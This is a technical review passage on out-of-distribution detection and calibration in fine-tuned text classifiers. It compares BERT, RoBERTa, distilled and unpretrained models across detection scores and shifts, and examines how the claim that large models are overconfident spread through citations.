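Their experiments used pretrained image models and ten shifts in which the classes stayed the same. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar images and 59.3% on shifted ones. Training only a head on frozen features averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and training the head before fine-tuning the whole model averaged 85.7% and 68.9%. Full fine-tuning did better than frozen features on the two mildest shifts, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the mechanism was less clear. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of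 familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The familiar images' features moved more, as predicted, but the shifted images' features moved nearly as much, while the theory describes features outside the training data as staying fixed.

The theorem doesn't by itself establish that fine-tuning causes overconfidence. It concerns squared error on inputs that have a correct answer, not softmax confidence or detector performance. It also doesn't imply that outputs become too large. In the two-dimensional example, the output for (0, 1) was too small, but a head that started at 2 would have ended at 1.82 and made the output nearly twice the correct value. The linear argument also doesn't show that fine-tuning removes the information a distance score needs, since the uncovered directions keep their pretrained features. Chen and colleagues also describe distorted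 features, but they mean that fine-tuning erases general properties of a text, such as its length, from the features. This is closer to feature collapse and needs separate evidence, including their tests of head-first training on text.

### What the arguments predict about larger models

Only the cross-entropy argument gives a direct reason to expect larger models to do worse. A network with more capacity can separate its training set sooner, so it spends more of its training reducing the loss by raising its confidence. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that calibration worsened as image networks grew. But the prediction assumes that larger and smaller models train for equally long with the same weight regularization, and it applies directly to the size of the probabilities and only indirectly to detection. It is also only a tendency, since Xiao and colleagues found that larger versions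 of pretrained language models were better calibrated on text from new domains.

Neither the missing "none" output nor the ReLU theorem implies that overconfidence grows or shrinks with model size. Larger models have longer feature vectors, with more directions that the head can't use, but these extra directions do no harm by themselves. MSP fails when an unfamiliar text looks ordinary or extreme in the few directions the head uses, which can happen with 10 features or 10,000. A score that uses the whole vector can use the extra directions to detect unfamiliar text.

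Large pretrained models should suffer less from feature overlap, because a network that has learned to represent many kinds of text is less likely to give two different kinds the same features. Pearce and colleagues found support for this when they fine-tuned EfficientNetB1, an image network with broad pretraining, on five specialised datasets. MSP's AUROC averaged 99.0%, and the density score's rounded to 100%. These results are due to pretraining rather than size, as EfficientNetB1 has fewer parameters than the ResNet18 they had trained from scratch. The datasets were also different and very unlike one another (satellite photographs and pictures of pets, for instance), so the results are weak evidence about how well either score would detect a subtle shift, such as a new intent in the same booking assistant.

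Kumar and colleagues' argument leaves open whether larger models perform better after fine-tuning. If larger models have better pretrained features, they could lose more from fine-tuning, relative to their own frozen features, and still outperform smaller models. Testing this requires comparing fine-tuned models of different sizes, and separately comparing each one with its own frozen version.

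## Detection experiments across model types and sizes

Much of the later work on this question cites an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, who used eleven sentiment classifiers as out-of-distribution detectors. They trained each classifier on the short film-review sentences of SST-2, then recorded its MSP on the SST-2 test sentences and on text from five other datasets: newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), the English half of a translation dataset (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and SNLI). All five are datasets for other tasks, so the experiment covers only cross-task shift.

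Seven of the eleven classifiers had no pretrained network. One was a bag-of-words model, and the other six fed ready-made word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) into a plain average, an LSTM or a ConvNet, a network that responds to short runs of words. The remaining four were pretrained transformers: DistilBERT, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. FAR95 here is the false-alarm rate, the share of film reviews wrongly flagged as out-of-distribution.

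| Classifier | Mean FAR95 (lower is better) | Mean AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| Average, word2vec | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| Average, GloVe | 76.9% | 64.5% |
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.4% | 60.4% |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 66.9% | 69.5% |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT-base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT-large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
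| RoBERTa-large | 43.0% | 88.7% |

Every pretrained model beat every unpretrained one on both average FAR95 and average AUROC. The smallest gap in FAR95 was 20 points, between RoBERTa and the GloVe ConvNet, and the smallest gap in AUROC was 11 points, between DistilBERT and the same ConvNet. If "small" means a classifier without pretraining, the small models were much worse detectors in these experiments.

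Some models did worse than guessing. On the newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had a FAR95 of 100% and an AUROC of 17%, which means that a random post about motorcycles or computer hardware usually got a higher confidence than a random film review. Length may be part of the reason, since newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences and a bag-of-words model can add up evidence over every word. But it can't be the whole reason, because the model that averaged word2vec vectors did almost as badly, with an AUROC of 19%.

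Accuracy does not explain the ranking either. The word2vec LSTM was the most accurate unpretrained classifier on SST-2, at 87.5%, but the worst detector of all eleven models. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining data and the pretraining task itself may both contribute to pretrained transformers' robustness, but they did not test either explanation.

BERT-large was only slightly better than BERT-base on average, by 2.5 points of FAR95 and 0.3 points of AUROC. The advantage was also inconsistent, as BERT-large had a higher AUROC on newsgroup posts (87% against 83%) but a lower one on image captions (91% against 93%). DistilBERT did worse than BERT-base on all five datasets by both measures. This is evidence against smaller models being better detectors, although distillation rather than size could explain the result.

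### Why RoBERTa had the best AUROC but a poor FAR95

RoBERTa had the highest average AUROC of the eleven models, but its FAR95 was 12.5 points worse than BERT-large's and slightly worse than DistilBERT's.

| OOD texts | FAR95, BERT-large | FAR95, RoBERTa | AUROC, BERT-large | AUROC, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 29% | 22% | 87% | 90% |
| Multi30K | 23% | 61% | 91% | 89% |
| RTE | 29% | 36% | 89% | 90% |
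| SNLI | 28% | 29% | 90% | 92% |
| WMT16 | 44% | 65% | 85% | 83% |

On the image captions and the translation sentences, RoBERTa's AUROC was only 2 points lower than BERT-large's, but its FAR95 was 38 and 21 points higher, respectively. Because the false-alarm version of FAR95 depends on the most confident OOD texts, it can rank detectors in the opposite order from AUROC.

Two invented detectors show how one detector can have a higher AUROC than another but a worse FAR95. The first gives 90% of the captions a lower confidence than any film review, but gives the other 10% confidences distributed exactly like those of the reviews. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. To catch 95% of all captions, it has to catch half of the remaining 10%, and a threshold that does so also flags half of the reviews, so its FAR95 is 50%. The second detector spreads the captions evenly among the least confident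 30% of reviews. Its AUROC is only 85%, but it can catch 95% of the captions by flagging 28.5% of the reviews, so its FAR95 is 28.5%.

The first detector is better at ranking but much worse at the 95% threshold, because the group of confident captions is larger than the 5% it can miss under FAR95. If that group made up 4% of the captions, the FAR95 would be zero.

RoBERTa's FAR95 of 61% on image captions means that the most confident 5% of captions got higher probabilities than about 61% of the film reviews did. For BERT-large the figure was 23%. To catch 95% of stray captions with RoBERTa, an operator would also have to send most of the genuine reviews to the fallback.

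A difference other than size, such as RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus, is a likelier explanation for RoBERTa-large's problem, because BERT-large is about as large and did not have it. No other result in the experiment looks like evidence against larger models.

The design has other limits. All eleven classifiers learned the same two-class task, so the results might not carry over to tasks with many classes. The unfamiliar texts came from datasets with obviously different content and often a different length, which makes them easier to detect than texts on a new topic within the same domain. Each result is published as a single number, with no measure of variation across training runs, so a gap as small as the one between BERT-base and BERT-large could be due to chance.

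### Requests that an assistant does not support

Experiments on dialogue systems fill part of this gap. Their classifiers choose between many intents, the things a user may want the system to do. The unfamiliar texts are examples of semantic shift because they are requests in the same style for something the system doesn't offer.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard dataset of this kind, now usually called CLINC150. It has 150 intents in ten domains, from bank transfers to jokes, with 100 training queries each, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing". When Larson and colleagues set a threshold on each classifier's probability, a linear bag-of-words classifier caught 18% of the out-of-scope test queries, a ConvNet 31% and BERT 52%. BERT again did best,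 but it missed almost half of the out-of-scope queries even though it assigned 96% of the in-scope ones to the right intent.

A much simpler classifier came close to BERT, catching 49% of out-of-scope examples. It was a small network on top of sentence vectors from another pretrained model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. When Larson and colleagues abandoned thresholds and trained the classifiers on 100 out-of-scope examples as a 151st class, the simpler classifier caught 47% and BERT caught 40%. BERT therefore doesn't catch the most under every method, but the results are limited evidence about novelty scores, because the second method uses unfamiliar text in training and neither comparison holds the number of false alarms equal across models.

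Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled comparison in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They used the intent datasets CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS, reported AUROC, and averaged every result over ten runs. The unfamiliar requests in ROSTD are mostly subjective, vague or emotional. In SNIPS, which has only seven intents, the unfamiliar requests come from intents left out of training.

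| Classifier, scored with MSP | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 91.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| LSTM | 90.9% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| ConvNet | 94.1% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| RoBERTa | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |

The pretrained model scores highest on all three datasets, but the models without pretraining are no longer close to chance. A bag-of-words model averaged 54.2% when it was trained on film sentiment and tested on text from other tasks, but here it exceeds 91% on every dataset. This may be because most intents depend on a few telling words, such as "transfer" or "balance", that other requests often don't contain, while sentiment words appear in nearly any kind of text.

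When AUROCs are high, a small difference between them can mean a large difference in practice. On CLINC150, RoBERTa's AUROC is less than 6 points higher than the bag-of-words model's. But at a threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests, the bag-of-words model wrongly accepts 43.9% of unsupported requests, compared with 12.5% for RoBERTa.

RoBERTa also keeps its advantage when the score is Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features, and its AUROC rises to between 97.6% and 99.8%. The ConvNet gains on two of the datasets but falls from 93.7% to 87.1% on SNIPS, so its features are a less dependable basis for measuring distance. Podolskiy and colleagues found that many of RoBERTa's errors involved requests close in meaning to a supported one. For example, the model accepted a request to read a friend's text message because it supported sending one.

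Pretrained transformers have also improved out-of-distribution detection outside text. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports that large pretrained transformers raised AUROC from 85% to more than 96% on a hard pair of image datasets with similar classes. On a genomics benchmark, a pretrained transformer raised it from 66% to 77%.

### Base, large and distilled versions

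Pretraining helps detection, but fewer experiments test whether a larger pretrained model detects OOD texts better or worse than a smaller one. For fine-tuned models, the most direct comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who tested RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, along with BERT-base. They scored texts with Mahalanobis distance, on fine-tuned and on frozen features, and averaged the results over four pairs of datasets for each kind of shift. Their FAR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted.

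| Model | Features | FAR95, background shift | FAR95, semantic shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | frozen | 60.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT-base | fine-tuned | 85.1% | 33.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | frozen | 58.7% | 83.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuned | 83.3% | 34.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are "not necessarily better at OOD detection", and RoBERTa-large does worse than RoBERTa-base in all four comparisons. With frozen features, it is 29 points worse under background shift and 13 points worse under semantic shift. After fine-tuning, the gaps are only 2.4 and 0.7 points.

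The two fine-tuned models perform almost equally under each kind of shift, but both do much worse under background shift. Under semantic shift, both accept about a third of the unfamiliar texts. Under background shift, both accept more than 80%. A random score would accept 95%, which leaves little room for one model to be worse than the other.

The poor result for RoBERTa-large's frozen features may also be partly due to how Chen and colleagues extracted them. They used the last layer's vector for a special token at the start of the text. When they instead averaged the last layer's vectors over all tokens in RoBERTa-base, FAR95 with frozen features fell from 70.7% to 56.4% under semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.1% under background shift. They didn't repeat this test for RoBERTa-large, so its deficit is well established for only one choice of vector and might shrink or grow with another.

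RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large detect cross-task shift about equally well. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five models on each of four datasets and tested them on text from other tasks. With the usual Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features, the average AUROC was 96.7% for RoBERTa-base, 96.8% for RoBERTa-large and 95.8% for DistilRoBERTa, a distilled version. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens in all layers, the three models scored within 0.05 points of one another, at about 99.2%. The distilled model's features therefore contained nearly all the information needed to detect this kind of shift, but the standard score did not use all of it.

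Another comparison of distilled and full models shows how much their ranking depends on the detection score. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on two sentiment datasets, a topic dataset and a question dataset. They tested each model mainly on text from other tasks and averaged the results over 480 combinations of datasets, random seeds and stages of training.

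| Score | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.2% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Energy | 88.1% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 94.1% | 95.9% | 91.7% |

RoBERTa has the highest AUROC with MSP or energy and the lowest with Mahalanobis distance, so whether it appears better or worse than DistilBERT at detecting unfamiliar text depends on the score used. DistilBERT has a lower AUROC than BERT in every row, but by at most 1.8 points, a much smaller gap than Hendrycks and colleagues found with film reviews alone.

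Other choices in an experiment can easily obscure differences of this size. The AUROCs behind each average in the table have a standard deviation of 7 to 12 points, though much of this comes from the mixture of datasets. Colombo and colleagues found that detection usually got worse as fine-tuning continued, even after the models had converged. A comparison of sizes can therefore change depending on when the experimenter stops training each model.

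The choice of layer also makes comparisons between models uncertain. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023), which covers four models and more than 186 pairs of datasets, reports that the last layer is rarely the best one for distance scores. Most comparisons use the last layer, so a model that ranks lower in them may hold the relevant information in an earlier layer.

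These results show no consistent effect of model size on detection among fine-tuned models of this generation. BERT-large performs slightly better than BERT-base with MSP under cross-task shift. With Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa-large performs slightly worse than RoBERTa-base under background and semantic shift, and equally well under cross-task shift. These comparisons do not establish how size affects detection in the LLaMA and Qwen families, which reach billions of parameters.

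### How the claim about large models spread

Papers often present overconfidence on unfamiliar text as a known weakness of large fine-tuned models, which is odd given these results. The idea seems to come from a finding about confidence levels that later authors linked to studies of other topics.

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report an early experiment in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained a ConvNet and a BERT classifier on 15 newsgroup topics, then measured each model's confidence on posts about 5 unseen topics, a semantic shift. BERT was more accurate on the familiar topics but assigned very high probabilities to its predictions for many posts about the unseen ones. Kong and colleagues attribute this to over-parameterization, because a model with very many parameters and little labelled data can easily overfit and become overconfident.

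The observation is sound, but the experiment does not fully support the explanation, since Kong and colleagues did not compare BERT models of different sizes. Their experiments use BERT-base, and they mention the 11 billion parameters of T5, another pretrained model, only to illustrate the problem.

Kong and colleagues also chose a measure that depends on how low a classifier's confidence is on unfamiliar texts, not only on how it ranks them against familiar ones. It averages detection performance over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5. In their example, two classifiers both have a perfect AUROC, but one gives unfamiliar texts confidences of 0.8 and 0.85 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.15. The first scores 0 on this measure and the second scores 0.77.

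This measure is reasonable if users will take the probabilities at face value, but poor if an operator can choose the threshold. It also can't work for a two-class problem, because the top probability is never below 0.5 and a film-review classifier would score 0 however well it ranked the texts. So BERT can be more confident than a ConvNet on unseen newsgroup topics and still be the better detector, as RoBERTa was in tests by Podolskiy and colleagues.

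Even the finding about confidence did not hold in every study. A few months earlier, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) had reported that a model without pretraining was overconfident on text from new domains, while BERT and RoBERTa were significantly better calibrated. However, the original classes still applied to that text.

*Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with showing that models like BERT are more robust to OOD data. Chen, Bi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Hendrycks and colleagues were the first to show that pretrained transformers improved OOD detection with MSP.

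A year later, Chen and colleagues opened their paper on fine-tuning by saying that fine-tuned models are notoriously overconfident on OOD inputs, citing Hendrycks and colleagues. The citation partly supports this claim, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretrained transformers do not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar text. RoBERTa, for example, was confident on image captions. But the fine-tuned transformers were the best detectors in that experiment, so it is not evidence that they are especially weak at detecting OOD inputs.

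In *Learning Shortcuts*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) write that fine-tuning worsens miscalibration and that researchers attribute this to excessive parameterization. They also report that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones on out-of-domain data, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on the number of parameters.

Results about accuracy may have added to the confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that "larger models are not necessarily more robust". This refers to how much accuracy falls on new text, but it is easy to read as a statement about detection. For example, when classifiers trained on SST-2 were tested on the longer IMDb reviews, BERT-base lost 4.4 points of accuracy and BERT-large lost 5.3, though BERT-large remained more accurate.

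The word "detector" causes a similar problem in research on recognizing AI-written text. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that larger fine-tuned detectors do better on text like their training data but generalize somewhat less well. These detectors are classifiers that label text as "human" or "machine", so a study can find that they mislabel a new kind of text without testing whether their confidence would have marked it as unfamiliar.

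## Calibration studies across model sizes

Calibration studies test for overconfidence directly, but only on texts that have a correct answer, so they cover familiar text and background shift but not cross-task shift.

### The result from image networks

The expectation that larger models are more overconfident comes from a study by Guo and colleagues. They trained residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one series they varied the number of layers, with 64 filters in each, and in another they varied the number of filters in a 14-layer network. ECE grew substantially with size in both series, though even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer residual network was more accurate but much too confident.

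The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the networks are on unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues also say they can't claim causality. The 110-layer network's calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so at least some of the overconfidence came from how the network was trained.

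Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families, many of them pretrained. On images similar to their training data, the larger models in most families had slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE). On images with added blur, compression and other distortions, the larger models in most families had lower ECE. More pretraining data made models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After a simple recalibration, one network's ECE was between 1.8% and 1.9% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

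Recent image studies don't agree on a single trend either. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that larger networks trained from scratch still tend to be worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images and become better calibrated, or slightly overconfident, under distribution shift. Pretraining may explain the difference, but the architectures have changed too, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

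### Pretrained transformers and models without pretraining

Kong and colleagues argue that the number of parameters causes overconfidence. If so, BERT should be much worse calibrated than a small network without pretraining. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, by Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett, had already compared such models. Its small models, DA and ESIM, have 382,000 and 4 million parameters and start from ready-made word vectors. Its large models, the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, have about 110 million parameters each.

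They trained each model on three tasks and tested it on familiar and shifted text. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained on sentences based on image captions (SNLI) and used several other genres (MNLI) for the shifted test. In the paraphrase task, the shift was from Quora questions to tweets, which, like the shift in the inference task, is a background shift. In the third task, the model picks the likeliest of four continuations of a sentence, and the shifted set, HellaSWAG, contains examples chosen to exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs.

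| Model | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI (shifted) | Quora (familiar) | Twitter (shifted) | SWAG (familiar) | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 3.37 | 9.79 | 5.98 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 3.65 | 8.38 | 7.01 | 19.57 |
| BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 2.71 | 8.51 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |

ESIM has ten times as many parameters as DA and a higher ECE on all three in-distribution test sets, which fits the pattern in image networks, where larger models tend to be worse calibrated. BERT has nearly 30 times as many parameters as ESIM but a lower ECE than either small model on Quora and SWAG. Under distribution shift, both pretrained models are better calibrated than both small ones on MNLI and HellaSWAG. On tweets they have no advantage, and ESIM has the lowest ECE of the four models.

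In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a pretrained model was also better calibrated than one with no pretraining, though both were overconfident. The pretrained model, a fine-tuned BERT-like encoder, had an ECE between 4.1% and 9.6%, depending on how much of the training data it got. The other, a classifier that only counts short word sequences, had an ECE of 12.3% with a twentieth of the data and 15.9% with all of it.

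The models in these comparisons differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. The results are evidence against the idea that a very large number of parameters must ruin calibration, but they can't isolate the effect of size.

### One family in several sizes

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, came closer to isolating the effect of model size by fine-tuning five BERT models that share an architecture and pretraining data but range from 4 million to 110 million parameters. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs.

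| Layers and width | SNLI (familiar) | SNLI model on MNLI | Quora (familiar) | Quora model on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 128 | 2.61 | 19.64 | 3.06 | 8.89 |
| 4 layers, 256 | 3.64 | 15.61 | 2.79 | 10.03 |
| 4 layers, 512 | 3.63 | 14.55 | 3.87 | 9.01 |
| 8 layers, 512 | 4.46 | 15.43 | 3.08 | 8.84 |
| 12 layers, 768 (BERT-base) | 2.70 | 7.25 | 1.54 | 7.59 |

The smallest model's ECE is almost three times BERT-base's when the data shift from captions to other genres. The difference is much smaller when the data shift from Quora to Twitter, and the second-smallest model does worst.

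The smallest model had a lower ECE than BERT-base on familiar text in four of the six datasets that Dan and Roth tested. The difference was clearest on SST-2, where the smallest model's ECE was 4.49% and BERT-base's was 8.07%. BERT-base was right on 90.6% of these film-review sentences, so its average confidence may have been close to 99%. Guo and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence in image networks.

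Some of the other differences on familiar text are too small to rely on. The test set for grammatical acceptability has only 532 sentences. A two-class model can use only the five bins above 50% confidence, so each bin holds an average of about 106 sentences. At 80% accuracy, chance alone can easily move a bin's measured accuracy by 4 points, so the smallest model's 2-point advantage on that set is weak evidence. The inference test sets have nearly 5,000 examples each, and the 12-point gap on MNLI is far too large to be this kind of noise.

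Dan and Roth also tested ALBERT, which has 12 layers like BERT-base but reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has only 12 million parameters. Its ECE was 0.86% on SNLI and 8.36% under the shift to MNLI. Its calibration was much closer to BERT-base's than to that of the other small models. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to calibration, though ALBERT's pretraining also differs from BERT's.

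Xiao and colleagues extended the comparison to five families: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They fine-tuned the base version (roughly 110 to 140 million parameters) and large version (roughly 335 to 350 million) of each, and ran every experiment six times. They tested shifts from film to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI (the reverse of Dan and Roth's test) and from SWAG to HellaSWAG. The large versions tended to have a slightly higher ECE on familiar text and a lower one on shifted text, except on SWAG, where they were significantly better calibrated even on familiar examples. Xiao and colleagues recommend the larger version to anyone who has the resources to run it.

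More recent studies don't confirm that small models do slightly better on familiar text. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models fine-tuned to find inconsistencies in medical reports had an ECE of 16.5% with four layers and about 3% with six or more. The deeper models were far more confident, with at least 80% of their scores near 0 or 1, compared with 39% for the four-layer model. They were also better calibrated, because their extreme scores were usually right. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned much larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to predict which content people would "like". Both were very well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.87% and 0.56%.

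### A case in which the larger model was worse

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023) report a counterexample under shift in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to find the answer to a question in a passage. They trained it only on English and tested it on between 7 and 12 languages, so the shift is mainly one of language. Confidence is a softmax over the 20 best candidate answers, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

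| Test set | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, large | ECE, base | ECE, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | 54.93% | 56.02% | 12.38% | 21.60% |
| TyDiQA | 50.04% | 56.91% | 14.78% | 20.27% |
| MLQA | 39.00% | 43.94% | 24.95% | 26.86% |

On all three test sets, XLM-R-large is more accurate but worse calibrated than the smaller version. The paper states that calibration improves with size, but this holds only for mT5, the other model family in the comparison, whose ECE on MLQA fell from 33.80% in the smallest version to 27.40% in the largest. The cause of XLM-R's result is unknown. Both XLM-R versions were trained for three epochs, so the larger one may have fitted the English examples sooner and spent more of its training raising its confidence, as expected from the cross-entropy argument.

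### How much of the advantage is higher accuracy

The larger models that had lower ECE under shift were also more accurate, and accuracy lowers ECE by itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with a simple case. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right with frequency $a$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |q - a|,$$

which is $q - a$ when the model is overconfident. Two models that are always 90% confident have ECEs of 20% and 10% if they are right 70% and 80% of the time. The more accurate one gets the better score without being any more cautious.

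To remove this effect, the same paper compares two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong. Under this comparison, many apparent calibration advantages shrank or reversed. The experiments used prompted language models rather than fine-tuned classifiers, but published results allow a rougher check on the classifiers. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. Here is the sum for models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, with the two BERT-base results listed separately because they come from different studies.

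| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Maximum average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 60.91% | 12.78% | 73.7% |
| BERT-base (Desai and Durrett) | 73.52% | 7.03% | 80.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 78.79% | 3.62% | 82.4% |
| Smallest BERT | 47.73% | 19.64% | 67.4% |
| BERT-base (Dan and Roth) | 69.88% | 7.25% | 77.1% |

On the unfamiliar genres, BERT-base was 22 points more accurate than the smallest BERT. If these models were overconfident throughout, it was also about 10 points more confident. Its ECE was lower because it made enough fewer mistakes to outweigh the extra confidence.

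The Twitter results support the same conclusion. BERT-base was only 1.4 points more accurate than the smallest BERT, and its ECE was only 1.3 points lower, so the larger size hardly improved accuracy or calibration. Average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, which is about 95% for both models.

Calibration also improved with size in two studies of generative models. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) fine-tuned language models to choose from a fixed set of options. Expected calibration error fell from 15.9% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 5.0% in one with 4 billion, while accuracy rose from 58% to 84%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that chat models of different sizes state nearly the same level of confidence in words, and that calibration improves with size because accuracy rises toward that level.

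HellaSWAG is an exception. DA, ESIM and BERT were right on 32% to 34% of its examples, but their ECEs were 40%, 20% and 13%, so differences in accuracy explain very little of the gap. BERT was less confident than DA on these examples, which were chosen to be difficult for pretrained models. Its average confidence can't have been above 47.1%, while DA's was probably about 73%. Pretraining is a more likely reason than size, because RoBERTa-base and BERT-base have similar ECEs despite very different pretraining data, while both small models lack a pretrained network.

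A smaller calibration error helps someone who reads the probabilities, whatever its cause. Minderer and colleagues compared two image models. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. When a model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate one had the lower total penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%. However, a lower ECE that comes from higher accuracy is not evidence that the model can detect unfamiliar text.

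### Why a well-calibrated model can be a poor detector

Suppose a large and a small classifier learn sentiment from film reviews and then label restaurant reviews. For simplicity, each assigns every label a confidence of either 95% or 60%.

| | Large, films | Large, restaurants | Small, films | Small, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews given 95% | 90% | 88% | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy on those reviews | 95% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
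| Accuracy on reviews given 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% | 90.8% | 88% | 59% |
| ECE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.5% |

The large classifier is perfectly calibrated on both kinds of review, but MSP barely distinguishes them, with an AUROC of 51% if ties count as half. The small classifier is badly calibrated on restaurant reviews, but its confidence drops on them often enough to give MSP an AUROC of 75%. The large classifier is still the better choice for correct sentiment labels.

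Improving the large classifier's AUROC with MSP would worsen its calibration. The classifier is almost equally accurate on the two sources, so calibrated probabilities must have almost the same average on both. To flag restaurant reviews with MSP, it would have to give low confidence to labels that are nearly always right. A feature-based score, such as Mahalanobis distance, avoids this conflict because it can detect that a review is about restaurants without changing the probabilities.

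When Xiao and colleagues used maximum softmax probability (MSP) from BERT-base to detect shifted text, the false-alarm version of FAR95 was relatively high for sentiment and inference. They suggest this is because the models still predict well on the shifted text. This supports Arora and colleagues' view that a low detection score under background shift may not be a fault.

Desai and Durrett consider calibration the more general aim, since detection assumes a sharp boundary between domains and real text often changes gradually. Their reasoning holds for restaurant reviews, but not for the central bank article. No sentiment label is correct for that article, so higher accuracy can't offset higher confidence, and an operator can't predict how the larger models will handle it from their lower ECE on MNLI.

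## Experiments comparing models before and after fine-tuning

In separate 2023 studies, Uppaal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared out-of-distribution detection with RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning. Each group scored texts with the model's frozen features, fine-tuned the same network on the in-distribution texts, and scored the same texts again with the fine-tuned features. The pretraining, architecture and size stay the same, so any change in detection comes from fine-tuning. Comparisons between fine-tuned models, such as BERT and RoBERTa or a base and a large version, can't show this effect.

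This design works only for scores based on the feature vector. MSP needs a trained head, which a frozen model doesn't have, so it has no "before" value. The experiments therefore test whether fine-tuning damages the features a detector could use, which is a narrower question than whether it makes a classifier overconfident.

Even with the pretrained weights frozen, the detector uses information from the task, because both studies compute the class means and covariance for Mahalanobis distance from the labelled training set.

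### Opposite effects under background and semantic shift

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs with the usual cross-entropy loss. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD texts missed, for detection with Mahalanobis distance.

| Trained on | OOD texts | Shift | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | seven other datasets | cross-task | 0% to 1.2% | 8.7% to 28.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | background | 0.4% | 61.8% |
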